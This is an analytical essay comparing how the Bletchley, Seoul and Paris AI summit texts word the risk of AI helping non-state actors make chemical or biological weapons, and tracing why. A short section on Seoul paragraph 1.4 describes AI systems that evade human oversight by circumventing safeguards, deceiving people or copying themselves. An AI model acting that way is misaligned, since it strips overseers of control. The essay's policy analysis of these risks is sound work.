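"Biotechnology" can cover laboratory accidents, which "biological weapons" excludes. The UK had recently taken a similarly broad approach at home. *UK Biological Security Strategy 2023* (Dowden, 2023), a statement to Parliament by the deputy prime minister, presented pandemics, biological weapons and biological accidents as parts of one spectrum. In its introduction to the summit, the UK government also defined AI safety as the prevention of harms that "could be deliberate or accidental".

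The Declaration's sentence about misuse and problems of control in certain "domains" also supports this reading, because the name of a field fits it naturally. A weapon is not a domain, and weapons relate much more to misuse than to problems of control.

There is no sign that "biotechnology" was chosen to cover accidents. Dowden named weapons and accidents together, so the UK could have covered both without a vaguer word. The examples of biological harm from AI that the UK gave before the summit were attacks or weapons. At Bletchley, biosecurity came up in the session on misuse. Participants also discussed accidents, and the UK government's chair's summary suggests that governments might limit how often a machine may fail, but that passage concerns AI in general, not biology. The broad wording is useful to anyone worried about laboratory accidents, but this is more likely a side effect than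 the purpose.

### A mild word from the start

The remaining possibility is that the UK never included biological weapons in the text, so nobody had to remove them. This fits the known drafts best. Milligan and Deutsch described concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology as the position Britain wanted other countries to endorse. They also reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the UK was close to producing a final version.

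"Biotechnology" would not have been the UK's usual term. Matt Clifford, later one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, said in June 2023 that AI could create cyber and biological weapons that could cause many deaths, according to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). The UK government's press release of 25 October, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, announced that the summit would focus partly on non-state actors misusing AI "to design bioweapons". The next day Rishi Sunak warned in a speech, which The Herald quoted, that mistakes with AI "could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons". By then the EU's member states already had the final version of the Declaration.

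In the same week, the UK used one vocabulary when speaking for itself and another in the text it was asking others to endorse. When it announced the Declaration, the UK government kept to the agreed language and told the press about "cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation risks". The difference looks deliberate, although officials may also have treated "biotechnology" as a routine label for the same danger, as Biden's officials did in section 2(a) of his order.

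Sunak did push for strong language elsewhere in the declaration, and the phrase he wanted, "catastrophic harm", stayed in the final text. Perhaps his officials cared more about getting 28 countries to acknowledge a danger on that scale than about specifying its most likely form. A long list of weapons might also have taken longer to agree, and they had less than two months between the first talks and the deadline for the final wording.

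If that is roughly what happened, the UK's own choice and the breadth of the membership are one explanation, because a host that expects China or India to dislike a phrase can leave it out before showing them anything. Nobody then has to object, and later drafts show no trace of the omission. The signatories had changed by the time ministers named the weapons in Seoul, which is consistent with this, but the other evidence is mixed, since the UK also left weapons out of texts that China did not have to approve. The UK's drafts and its notes of conversations with other governments from September and early October 2023 could settle the matter. An early draft with "biological weapons" in it would show that somebody later removed the phrase, and the notes might show whether another government had asked for the change.

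## What does the Seoul Ministerial Statement say about chemical and biological weapons?

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names chemical and biological weapons in a single sentence, the second of paragraph 1.3. In it, the ministers recognise that a frontier model could pose "severe risks" if it were able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with the "development, production, acquisition or use" of either kind of weapon, or with their means of delivery. The statement's nineteen numbered paragraphs also cover investment, skills, energy use and public services.

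The statement names a weapon, which puts it on the third step of the scale of explicitness, one step above the Bletchley Declaration. The sentence also identifies who might seek the weapons and what AI would contribute, neither of which the Bletchley Declaration specifies. The ministers' promise to address this risk is harder to find, because it is in a different part of the statement and doesn't mention weapons.

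### The sentence on weapons

In the first sentence of paragraph 1.3, the ministers write that assessing frontier AI "may involve defining and measuring" capabilities that could pose severe risks. They then give help with chemical or biological weapons as an example. This is more specific than "biotechnology", the Bletchley Declaration's example of a shared concern. A government or developer could test for this capability, and testing requires a more precise target than the name of an industry.

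The ministers described the danger more precisely than the governments at Bletchley, but expressed less concern about it. The Bletchley governments were "especially concerned", while the ministers in Seoul only "recognize" that severe risks "could be posed" by a "potential" capability. "Potential" leaves open whether any model has the capability, and "could" leaves open whether such a capability would lead to severe harm. The ministers made no claim about existing models. The UK had gone further as chair at Bletchley, when it reported that GPT-4 and its equivalents already made attacks slightly easier for less sophisticated people.

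The capability may belong to a "model or system". A model is the trained program, while a system is the whole product built around it, including search tools, links to other software and safeguards. A model that gives poor advice about weapons on its own may give much better advice once it can look up research papers or run a chemistry program. Because the wording covers both models and systems, a developer could not satisfy it by showing that the model alone was harmless.

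"Meaningfully assist" is the vaguest phrase in the sentence, because the ministers did not say what to compare the help with. A chatbot that explains in general terms how nerve agents affect the body only repeats what is in an encyclopedia. One that worked out why a user's synthesis had failed would probably count, at least if the user could not have found the answer elsewhere. Many models will fall between these cases, and the result may depend on whether testers compare the model with a web search, a textbook or a human expert. President Biden's executive order used a similarly vague phrase, "substantially lowering the barrier of entry", but specified that the people being helped were "non-experts". The Seoul wording also covers help for a trained chemist, who may need quite different help from a beginner.

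The word "advancing", before the list of activities, broadens the sentence to include models that help with only part of a weapons project. A model is covered if it moves the project forward at one of the four stages, for example by helping a group choose a supplier or solve a single production problem.

The UK government used looser wording than the statement in its closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, where it wrote that severe risks could include helping "malicious actors" to acquire or use the weapons. It quoted the ministers' own phrase, "non-state actors", only in the notes to editors, and it ended the quotation before "means of delivery". "Malicious actors" may well include hostile governments, which "non-state actors" excludes. Someone who read only the body of the press release could therefore wrongly believe that the ministers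 had listed states' own weapons programmes among the severe risks.

### The debt to Resolution 1540

Much of this vocabulary appears in UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted twenty years before the summit, which required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from "non-State actors". The ministers' sentence ends with "as well as their means of delivery", a phrase that also appears in the first paragraph of the resolution's preamble. Their next sentence cites the resolution by name. It is fairly safe to infer that the ministers, or the officials who drafted for them, borrowed from it.

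| | Resolution 1540 | Seoul statement, paragraph 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Nuclear, chemical and biological | Chemical and biological |
| Who might seek them | Non-state actors, with a definition | Non-state actors, without a definition |
| Activities | Developing, acquiring, manufacturing, possessing, transporting, transferring and using | Development, production, acquisition and use |
| Means of delivery | Unmanned systems "specially designed" to deliver the weapons | No definition |
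| Where the help comes from | States, accomplices and financiers | Frontier AI models or systems |
| What governments must do | Give no support, pass and enforce laws, control materials | Nothing new |

The list of activities resembles the wording of the disarmament treaties as much as that of the resolution. "Production", for example, is closer to "produce" in the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, as UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) quotes it, than to the Security Council's "manufacture". The ministers left out possession, transport and transfer. Perhaps the drafters thought that AI would not help much with these activities, but the omission leaves a small gap. If a model helped a group move a finished weapon across a border undetected, a lawyer would have to argue that this was part of "acquisition" or "use".

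The Security Council defined its terms in a footnote, "for the purpose of this resolution only", so its definitions do not automatically apply to the Seoul statement. They would be the obvious place to look if anyone disputed what the ministers meant, but the definition of "means of delivery" might produce an odd result. It covers only missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed for these weapons. A shop-bought crop-spraying drone would not qualify, although a small group would be far more likely to have one than a missile. If the footnote's definition does not apply, the ministers' phrase could include the drone.

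The largest difference is the source of the help. The Council was worried about people and governments who assist a weapons project, and it required states to outlaw such assistance by non-state actors. A company is also a non-state actor, but laws written for accomplices and financiers would not easily cover one that unintentionally gave dangerous advice through its chatbot. The ministers focused on the model's capability rather than the helper's intentions, and a government can examine that capability before anyone has committed a crime.

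The ministers did not mention control lists or exports, although the resolution's requirement to control "related materials" might be the part that applies most directly to AI. The Security Council defined these materials to include equipment and technology on national control lists that someone could use to design or produce the weapons. A government could arguably put certain AI models on such a list and then restrict their export.

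### The missing nuclear and radiological weapons

The ministers' list of severe risks does not include nuclear weapons, which Resolution 1540 covers. The ministers also cited only the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, while paragraph 5 of the resolution names both of these and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

The statement also omits radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. This may be because the Security Council resolution does not list them either. Its closest reference is to a code of conduct on "Radioactive Sources", in the preamble. But the resolution mentions nuclear weapons in almost every paragraph, so either somebody decided to leave nuclear weapons out of the statement, or the drafters took their list of weapons from another source.

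The ministers did not say why they named chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones, so any explanation is an inference. One possible explanation is that a nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is extremely hard to obtain and which a chatbot's advice cannot supply. Many of the ingredients for chemical and biological weapons have civilian uses, so knowledge and skill may be more of an obstacle. A drafter who wanted to list only the likeliest dangers could have left out nuclear weapons for this reason.

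The other explanation is that a reference to the NPT could have been diplomatically awkward for India and Israel, which both signed the Seoul statement but are outside the treaty. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a research project that tracks states' nuclear policies, still recommends that Israel join. But this diplomatic concern would explain only why the statement omits the NPT, since the ministers could have named nuclear weapons without mentioning the treaty. Every signatory state already had a binding duty under Resolution 1540 to keep such weapons from non-state actors.

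Neither explanation fits easily with the G7 code of conduct and Biden's order of October 2023, which both covered all four kinds of weapon. All seven G7 countries signed the shorter list in Seoul less than seven months later. They had not rejected the longer one, because the ministers wrote that severe risks could come from help with chemical or biological weapons without suggesting that these were the only sources. A government could still call help with nuclear weapons a severe risk without contradicting the statement, but it could not cite the ministers' agreement in support.

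### The treaty sentence

After the sentence on weapons, the ministers "affirm the continuing importance of acting consistently with relevant international law". Their examples of such law are the two conventions, Resolution 1540 and international human rights law. The sentence ends "in accordance with each state's obligations".

This ending keeps the sentence from creating new duties. Countries that belong to a convention must already obey it, and signing the statement doesn't commit other countries to do so. Without the ending, someone could have read the sentence as an informal promise by all the signatories to act as if they belonged to both conventions. The ending makes no practical difference for Resolution 1540, which binds every signatory state.

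All 27 signatory countries except Israel have joined both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention on 13 January 1993 but has never ratified it, according to a table by the US-based Arms Control Association, which gives a date of ratification or accession for each of the other 26. Israel has not signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. UNODA's *Lists of States Parties, Signatory States and Non-Signatory States*, in a version with 185 members, puts it among eight countries that had neither signed nor joined, and lists the other 26 as members. That version matches the date of the Seoul summit, since the United Nations' *Report on universalization activities* (2024) records that the 186th member, Tuvalu, did not join until 28 June 2024.

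Israel's position has not changed since then. In November 2024, the United Nations listed it with Egypt and Syria under "No action expected in near future", and in 2026 UNODA counted it as one of the four countries that had neither signed nor joined. The EU's representative also signed the Seoul statement. The EU belongs to neither convention because only states can join, but all its member states belong to both.

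Israel does not reject the rules themselves. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Nadav Eshcar*, delivered in The Hague to the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, Eshcar (2025) declared that Israel shares the convention's "values, norms and goals". He said Israel adheres to export control regimes and belongs to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. He called the framework of Resolution 1540 "more crucial than ever". Israel also sends delegates to meetings about the biological convention. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a paper by the convention's small secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, lists Israel among the participants in the 2022 review conference. But the Geneva Protocol concerns use, so Israel has accepted no treaty ban on developing or stockpiling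 biological weapons. Israel has signed but not ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it has a weaker duty under general treaty law to avoid acts that would defeat the convention's purpose.

The phrase "in accordance with each state's obligations" suits Israel's situation, but that is the only evidence that the drafters added it for Israel. Such phrases are common in international texts, and this one may be there out of habit. It also comes directly after "international human rights law", where the signatories' obligations differ much more than they do on weapons. Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, for example, have not joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main human rights treaties. If a government did ask for the phrase, it may have been thinking of human rights rather than weapons.

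In the last sentence of the paragraph, the ministers "stress the importance of multilateral discussion to promote AI safety and security". They do not say where this discussion should take place or ask the regular meetings under the two conventions to consider AI.

### Four cases

Four cases show how much the paragraph covers.

The ministers' sentence would cover the case of a man with some training in chemistry who uses a chatbot to plan and correct his work on making a nerve agent, provided that the chatbot is a frontier system and its help is "meaningful". He is developing and producing a chemical weapon, and he is a non-state actor, at least if the term has the same meaning as in Resolution 1540, where it includes individuals. The ministers describe the model's capability as the risk, so the sentence would also apply if a test showed that the model could give such help, even if no one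 had used it to make a weapon.

If government scientists use the same chatbot for the same purpose on their ministry's orders, the chemistry and the weapon are identical, but the paragraph does not describe this as a severe risk of frontier AI, because its sentence on those risks covers only non-state actors. A state programme falls, at most, under the sentence in which the ministers affirm the importance of acting consistently with the existing treaty bans.

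State and non-state actors can be hard to tell apart in practice. Under the Security Council's definition, a government scientist who secretly works on a weapon at home is a non-state actor because he is not acting under the state's lawful authority. An armed group that receives weapons from a government is also a non-state actor. Eshcar alleged that Iran had developed chemical munitions and passed them to allied groups in the region. If such a group used an AI system to adapt weapons it had been given, the ministers' sentence would apply to the system's help to the group, but not to the programme that had supplied the weapons.

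A terrorist group might ask a model how to obtain radioactive material and spread it in a city. The group is the kind of actor the ministers had in mind, but the statement's sentence on chemical and biological weapons doesn't cover this case, however helpful the model is, because the weapon does its harm by radiation. Governments could still decide later that this capability poses a severe risk, because the statement's list of such risks is open-ended.

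If a group used a narrow biological design tool to redesign a protein in a toxin, the actor and the weapon would both fit the Seoul statement's description. Whether the statement covered the case would then depend on whether the tool is "frontier AI", a term the statement does not define. The Bletchley Declaration's definition includes some narrow systems that could cause harm, and the Seoul statement acknowledges the "achievements initiated" at that summit, which may suggest that the ministers meant the same thing. But the commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul the day before, published by the UK government, define frontier AI as only "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems", which would exclude the design tool.

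The statement applies more clearly when a general-purpose model operates the tool for the user. The ministers wrote "model or system", and paragraph 1.2 mentions the "broader system" into which a developer may build a model. A chatbot that runs a protein-design program for a group is such a system, so the relevant ability is that of the chatbot and program combined. Someone who runs the program without a chatbot may get the same result, but the statement doesn't cover the program on its own.

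### Evasion of human oversight

In paragraph 1.4, the ministers name AI systems that evade human oversight as a second source of severe risk. Such a system might circumvent its safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without explicit human permission. The ministers introduce this risk in almost the same words as the weapons risk, using "such severe risks could be posed" for both, and do not rank the two.

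The Seoul Ministerial Statement refers to a model's "capability" to assist with chemical or biological weapons, but to its "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight. A propensity is a tendency to do something unprompted. Testers need to check for one when the system itself might act, as in evading oversight, but for weapons they need to know only what the model can do when asked, because a person supplies the intention.

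The Bletchley Declaration treated misuse and problems of control together, and named biotechnology as a field of concern for both. The Seoul statement separates them and ties the weapons to deliberate acts by people. The Bletchley wording could cover a laboratory accident caused by faulty AI advice, but neither of the Seoul paragraphs does, because nobody was trying to make a weapon and no system was evading control. They also don't cover a system that begins to design a pathogen without being asked. If the system hid this from its operators, paragraph 1.4 would apply because it was evading oversight, regardless of what it was designing. Paragraph 1.3 would apply only if the AI system itself counted as a non-state actor or was helping a human group.

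The ministers went slightly further towards action in the passage on oversight than in the paragraph on weapons, where they proposed no safeguards. They acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of models with highly advanced agentic capabilities, meaning models that can carry out long tasks on their own, and mentioned working with developers on safeguards. This passage would also cover an agentic model that helped terrorists to make a weapon.

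### Thresholds and the French summit

The ministers' main promise concerned thresholds, the points at which a model's risk would be severe "without appropriate mitigations" (paragraph 1.2). A model that crosses a threshold would be too dangerous to use if nobody took precautions, but it may be safe enough to use with them.

In a hypothetical test, testers ask volunteers without specialist training to plan a difficult but harmless synthesis that requires skills similar to those needed to make a chemical weapon. Of those limited to a web search, 10 per cent produce a workable plan. Of those helped by a new model with its safeguards switched off, 30 per cent do. If governments had set the threshold at a doubling of the success rate, this model would be above it. The developer then switches the safeguards back on, the model refuses to help, and the rate falls back to 10 per cent. The model is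 still above the threshold, which concerns the risk without mitigations, but the developer now has some evidence that the precautions are adequate.

The choice of task and every number in this example would be debatable. The ministers proposed no figures, but they listed criteria that an assessment "may include", such as a model's capabilities, its safeguards and how well these withstand attack, its foreseeable misuses and the number of people it reaches. They also planned for their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, to share evaluation datasets "as appropriate". This qualification could matter a good deal for weapons, because a detailed set of test questions about nerve agents might help someone trying to make them.

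Paragraph 1.2 is limited in two ways. The ministers recognised their role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" models, which may not include models that a company uses only internally. They also recognised a role in promoting outside evaluations, but only of models developed in their own jurisdictions. A country whose residents used a foreign model would have to rely on the tests of the country where it was built.

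In paragraph W3, near the end of the statement, the ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds for severe risk and define the capabilities that could pose it. They have "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. Paragraph W3 does not mention chemical or biological weapons. It is connected to them only by the term "severe risks", which the ministers had illustrated with AI that helps weapon-makers (paragraph 1.3) and AI that evades oversight (paragraph 1.4). A list of capabilities would naturally start with these two, but the ministers did not require that.

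Because this link is indirect, I leave the statement on the third step of the scale. The fourth step is for statements in which governments commit themselves to act on the named weapon. One could argue for the fourth step because the ministers named a dangerous capability and promised to try to prepare proposals for defining such capabilities, but they did not commit to adopt a threshold for either weapon or to require a developer to test for one.

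Some accounts at the time made the plan sound firmer. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported that the countries had committed to "shared risk thresholds", and the UK government used almost the same words in its press release. The ministers used neither "red lines" nor "shared" when they wrote about thresholds. The most natural reading of paragraph W3 is that the countries would collaborate on a common set of thresholds. But the partners it names are companies, civil society and academics, so a government could set its own thresholds with its own experts and argue that it had kept to the text.

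The ministers also left open what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. In the same press release, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, described a consequence only for the companies' thresholds. She said that in Seoul the companies had agreed on thresholds of risk "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries had agreed to work together to set the thresholds where risks become severe. The summit in France opened on 10 February 2025, so the governments had less than nine months to produce their proposals.

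## Why could ministers agree on weapons wording in Seoul?

The Bletchley Declaration mentions "biotechnology", while the statement ministers agreed in Seoul less than seven months later mentions "chemical or biological weapons". No government has publicly explained the change. China endorsed the Bletchley text and stayed out of the ministers' statement, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the new wording. Most of the other governments at Bletchley accepted the mention of weapons. The day before, a smaller group, also without China, had agreed a text in Seoul that didn't mention weapons.

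### Who left and who joined

The EU and 25 countries endorsed both texts, and five countries endorsed only one. The last column of the table shows whether a country is among the 19 governments that *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists as main participants in the ministers' session.

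| Country | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement | On Japan's list of main participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | No | No |
| China | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ireland | Yes | No | No |
| Mexico | No | Yes | No |
| New Zealand | Only from October 2024 | Yes | No |

China is the only government on Japan's list that did not adopt the statement. Nine countries adopted it without being on the list: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. Some of them may have attended, since the list covers only "main" participants and other counts of attendance are higher. Saqib Bhatti, a junior British technology minister, said in a Commons debate on 23 May 2024 that ministers from "more than 28 nations" had come. Some governments may instead have agreed to the text from home.

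Ireland probably did not leave because of the weapons wording. The EU's representative signed the same text, and the European Commission had asked the Council, where Ireland has a seat, to approve it. Brazil's reasons are unknown, but like Ireland, it belongs to both conventions the ministers cited. It may simply have skipped the event, which CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes as a "mini summit" with lower attendance than Bletchley.

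New Zealand accepted the weapons wording in May 2024 and the milder Bletchley wording five months later. It evidently saw no conflict between them, and neither did the 25 countries that had endorsed them in the opposite order. These governments may have accepted the change from "biotechnology" to named weapons without changing their views.

### China's part in the Seoul summit

According to CSIS, the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, as at Bletchley, and not to the virtual leaders' session. An unnamed official in the South Korean president's office said that China would miss the leaders' session but had accepted the invitation to the ministers' meeting (Son, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable*). China's absence from the leaders' declaration therefore doesn't show that it objected to the text.

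The ministers' statement is different, because Chinese officials were there. In its closing press release, the UK government wrote that China had engaged in that day's discussions on AI safety, but did not mention that China had not signed the statement. Readers could learn that only by checking the list of signatories. Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, reported that China had been involved in the talks but did not sign, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) described China as present but not part of the agreements. But according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, Chinese representatives signed the ministerial statement. This must be a mistake, since China is missing from the lists of signatories that the British, Japanese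 and Australian governments published.

The day after the summit, the opposition spokesman Chris Bryant asked Bhatti in the House of Commons to "clear up whether [China] signed the ministerial statement". Bhatti's reply covered healthcare, elections and investment, but not China. In another answer in the same debate, the government argued that China needed to be "in the room" because AI crosses borders (Parallel Parliament, *AI Seoul Summit Debate*, 2024). It added that companies from China were among the 16 that had signed the safety commitments in Seoul, so Chinese participants had not boycotted the summit's agreements altogether.

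No Chinese official appears to have given a public reason for staying out. Trivium China's *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, compared China to a guest who comes to the party but won't have fun, which describes its conduct without explaining it. Any motive is an inference, and the statement contains several passages that China might have disliked:

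- The ministers said they were building on priorities that leaders had discussed the day before, in a session to which the hosts had not invited China.
- They gave a "unique role" to AI safety institutes. The leaders had just announced plans for a network of such institutes "among key partners", and China was not one of the partners.
- They cited international human rights law in the same sentence as the weapons treaties.
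- They recognised a role for governments in promoting outside evaluations of the most advanced models.

The reference to human rights law did not deter Saudi Arabia, but China may be more sensitive to such language in a text led by Western governments and their allies. The weapons sentence may also have deterred China, though less evidence supports this than the first two reasons on the list.

### Would China have objected to the weapons sentence?

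China had already accepted most of what the ministers wrote about weapons. It belongs to both conventions and, as a permanent member of the Security Council, voted for Resolution 1540, from which the ministers took much of their vocabulary. The only new idea in Seoul was that an AI model might help non-state actors make these weapons. China could more easily have argued that such a statement belonged in a UN forum than that it was wrong.

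Chinese specialists were also discussing the subject openly. Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, spoke at the ministers' session on AI safety. According to Concordia AI's transcript, he called for international "red lines" and for more attention to dangerous uses of chemistry. He also said that several academic laboratories in China were testing how AI could be misused in chemistry and biology. Tse was not speaking for the Chinese government, but it would be odd for Beijing to refuse to discuss a topic on which Chinese researchers were publishing.

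Most of the countries at Bletchley, including India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, accepted the stronger wording in Seoul. This also makes it harder to argue that the UK chose "biotechnology" in 2023 because it expected objections from a broad membership. Israel accepted the Seoul wording too, although it belongs to neither convention and had more reason than China to dislike a sentence citing both.

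China could still have kept weapons out of the Bletchley Declaration. A single government can block a phrase that everyone else would accept, and China was more likely than Indonesia to suspect that Western governments would use an agreed text against it. But nobody has reported a Chinese objection, and China would have been objecting to a sentence that closely follows its existing commitments.

### The leaders' declaration of 21 May

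The leaders' Seoul Declaration is a test of whether a smaller group produces plainer wording. Ten countries and the EU agreed to it: the G7 members, Australia, the Republic of Korea and Singapore. The group consisted of the United States and its close partners, and China, India and Brazil had no say in the text. If the main obstacle to naming weapons had been the need to satisfy a wide range of governments, these leaders could easily have named them.

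In the Australian government's copy, the Seoul leaders' declaration and its annex do not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or use the word "biotechnology". The leaders refer to a "broad range of risks from AI" but give no example of a deliberate attack. Both texts are on the first step of the explicitness scale, silence, which is one step below the Bletchley Declaration and two below the statement that the same governments' ministers agreed with 17 other countries a day later.

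The declaration has an indirect link to weapons. In its third paragraph, the leaders promise to keep supporting the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, which covers all four kinds of weapon of mass destruction. They chose not to repeat the code's wording on weapons, even though seven of the ten countries, along with the EU, had agreed to it the previous October.

The UK's statement on the same group's safety-testing session at Bletchley had not named weapons either. In the annex to the Seoul Declaration, the leaders said they might share information about models' capabilities and risks and create evaluations together, but they again did not say which dangers the evaluations should cover.

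A small group of like-minded governments is therefore not enough to produce explicit wording. China's absence may have been necessary for the ministers' sentence on weapons, but China was absent from both Seoul texts, so something else must explain why the ministers wrote one and the leaders did not.

One plausible reason is that the texts had different purposes. The leaders' declaration set out general priorities, and the annex described how public institutes would work together. The ministers planned to identify the point at which a model's risk becomes severe, so they had to give some idea of what counts as severe. Help with weapons was one of their two examples.

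Most of the documents from the week of the Bletchley summit follow the same pattern. Rules and testing guidance name specific weapons, while general principles use vaguer terms.

The Seoul ministers had a practical reason to take up severe risks at that point. The day before, 16 companies had promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and to take advice on them from "home Governments, as appropriate", as Bhatti told the Commons. A government would struggle to advise a company on its thresholds without its own view of which capabilities mattered.

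### Six more months of evidence

Governments also knew more about advanced AI in May 2024 than in November 2023, and were better equipped to study it. At the time of the Bletchley summit, the UK had only just announced its AI Safety Institute. By May 2024, according to Bhatti, the institute had tested advanced models before their release and published its first full results. The United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore, the Republic of Korea and the EU had also set up state-backed bodies for the same kind of work. The ministers' plan to define and measure dangerous capabilities was more realistic once several of their governments had staff who could try to do it.

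New evidence is a less convincing explanation for naming the weapons themselves. Several governments had already named them in October 2023, so they did not need six more months to recognise the danger. The Seoul ministers also cited no test result and acknowledged that they needed "more empirical data with regard to certain risks".

The ministers mention one new body of evidence, the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Governments had commissioned it at Bletchley, and an independent team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote it. The ministers "note" its publication and say that it helps governments reach a shared understanding of the risks, but they do not connect it to the sentence on weapons.

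The timing makes a connection between the report and the weapons sentence uncertain. The report came out in the week before the summit, but the European Commission had already shown EU governments a draft of the ministers' statement by 8 May. Some officials may have known the report's findings in advance, because experts from about 30 countries advised its writers. Someone could also have added the weapons sentence after that date.

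The interim report matches only half of the ministers' sentence, which names chemical weapons first. According to Concordia AI, Tse told the ministers that the report's section on dangerous uses of science covered only the misuse of biology, and he asked for chemistry to be added. The report also seems unlikely to have persuaded a government that doubted the danger. When Bhatti summarised it for the Commons, his examples of malicious use were disinformation, fraud and scams, and he noted that experts disagreed even about what current AI systems could do.

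### Wording that governments had already accepted

Officials who need to agree on a text quickly often reuse language from an earlier one, because governments find it awkward to reject words they have already accepted. Officials in Seoul could have drawn on two earlier texts.

The G7 code was the more recent. Its drafters had already linked AI to weapons and "non-state actors", and the leaders' declaration shows that the code was on the agenda that week. Japan, which chaired the G7 when its leaders agreed the code, also promoted the wider Hiroshima AI Process at the ministers' session. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reported that the country's representative told the meeting about the process's Friends Group, which brings in supporters from outside the G7. But the ministers did not cite the code, and they left out the radiological and nuclear weapons that it lists.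 The code also cannot have bound the 20 signatory countries outside the G7. At most, it explains why G7 members such as Canada or Italy had no difficulty with the sentence, but not why Kenya or the United Arab Emirates accepted it.

Resolution 1540 is a better explanation for those countries, because it already bound all of them. A minister from any of the 27 countries could tell colleagues at home that the passage on weapons added no legal duty and repeated a concern the Security Council had expressed in 2004. But the drafters of the Bletchley Declaration could have used the same resolution, so the change also depended on someone deciding to use it.

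The ministers took the phrase "non-state actors" from the resolution, which also let them avoid implying anything about governments' own laboratories. Bletchley's phrase, "intentional misuse", could cover misuse by anyone, so using it with "biological weapons" might have carried that implication.

An exchange in the British Parliament shows how awkward the broader wording could be. The UK government had described the people who might misuse AI as "malicious actors", and Bryant asked whether that included states. Bhatti replied that he could not "go into specific details for obvious reasons", and then talked about protecting elections. If the government had used the Seoul ministers' phrase, "non-state actors", he could have answered that the sentence on weapons did not cover states.

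The wording suggests a trade. Ministers named the weapons, which made the text more explicit, but restricted the sentence to actors that no government would defend. Nobody has reported that negotiators discussed it in those terms. If they did, that would help explain why India, Indonesia, Israel and Saudi Arabia signed, which China's absence cannot explain.

### What the EU's papers show

The EU's records are the best source on how the Seoul texts developed, but they don't cover the weapons sentence. Member states' officials discussed the three drafts by video conference on 8 May, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Information from the Commission to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024). The Council of the European Union recorded that the 13 May versions included changes "to reflect the feedback received from the delegations".

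The Council's note does not record which delegations commented, which passages the drafters changed, or whether any comment concerned weapons. EU governments had at most five days to respond, including a weekend.

The Commission asked for permission to negotiate and to sign in a single request because the organisers had given it so little notice. The Council planned for its ministers to approve the request without debate (as an "A item") on 21 May, the day of the leaders' session in Seoul and the day before the ministers' session. The request allowed for late changes, which could have included a sentence on weapons, since the EU had already accepted stronger language in the G7 code.

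None of the policy-area codes on the Council's note for Seoul stands for disarmament, and the same was true for Bletchley. Yet the Seoul text used the language of Resolution 1540, so the absence of arms-control officials from the EU's list is not enough to explain the vague word "biotechnology" in the Bletchley text. Somebody who knew the resolution's language probably worked on the Seoul text, perhaps in London, Seoul or Washington.

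The UK is the most likely source of the sentence on weapons. British ministers had warned about AI and bioweapons before Bletchley, and the UK government put biological and chemical weapons in the first bullet point of its closing press release. South Korean officials had other priorities. Son reported that an official in the president's office named fake news and deepfakes when explaining the link between AI safety and national security. In the British press release, the Korean minister Lee Jong-Ho spoke about low-power AI chips, which also appear in the ministers' statement. Each host may have brought its own concerns to the text, but no participant is on record as proposing the weapons sentence.

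The three drafts of 13 May could settle part of this, but they carry the same LIMITE marking as the Bletchley text. Their titles are public, and one gives a small clue about China. The Austrian Parliament lists the draft of the ministers' text as a joint statement "by countries attending the Ministers' session". The published title omits this phrase, which would have been wrong because China attended but did not join the statement. The phrase might also have been wrong about some of the nine countries missing from Japan's list, so the drafters may have had more than one reason to drop it.

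If the title was accurate, the organisers were still preparing a text for all attendees nine days before the ministers met. If that draft already contained the weapons sentence, its drafters were willing to put it to any country that attended, including China. If not, they may have added the sentence once they knew that China would not sign.

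## What does the Paris statement leave out, and was it bargained away?

The Paris statement does not mention weapons of any kind. It does not contain the words "weapon", "biological", "biotechnology", "chemical" or "nuclear", nor "misuse", "severe", "catastrophic" or "frontier". Even general terms such as "threat", "harm" and "security" are missing. This puts the statement on the first step of the scale of explicitness (silence), two steps below the text that ministers agreed in Seoul less than nine months earlier.

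No draft that has become public mentions weapons either, so there is no evidence that governments bargained such wording away. It seems more likely that the French hosts never included it, but this is an inference, because journalists have quoted only fragments of the earliest drafts.

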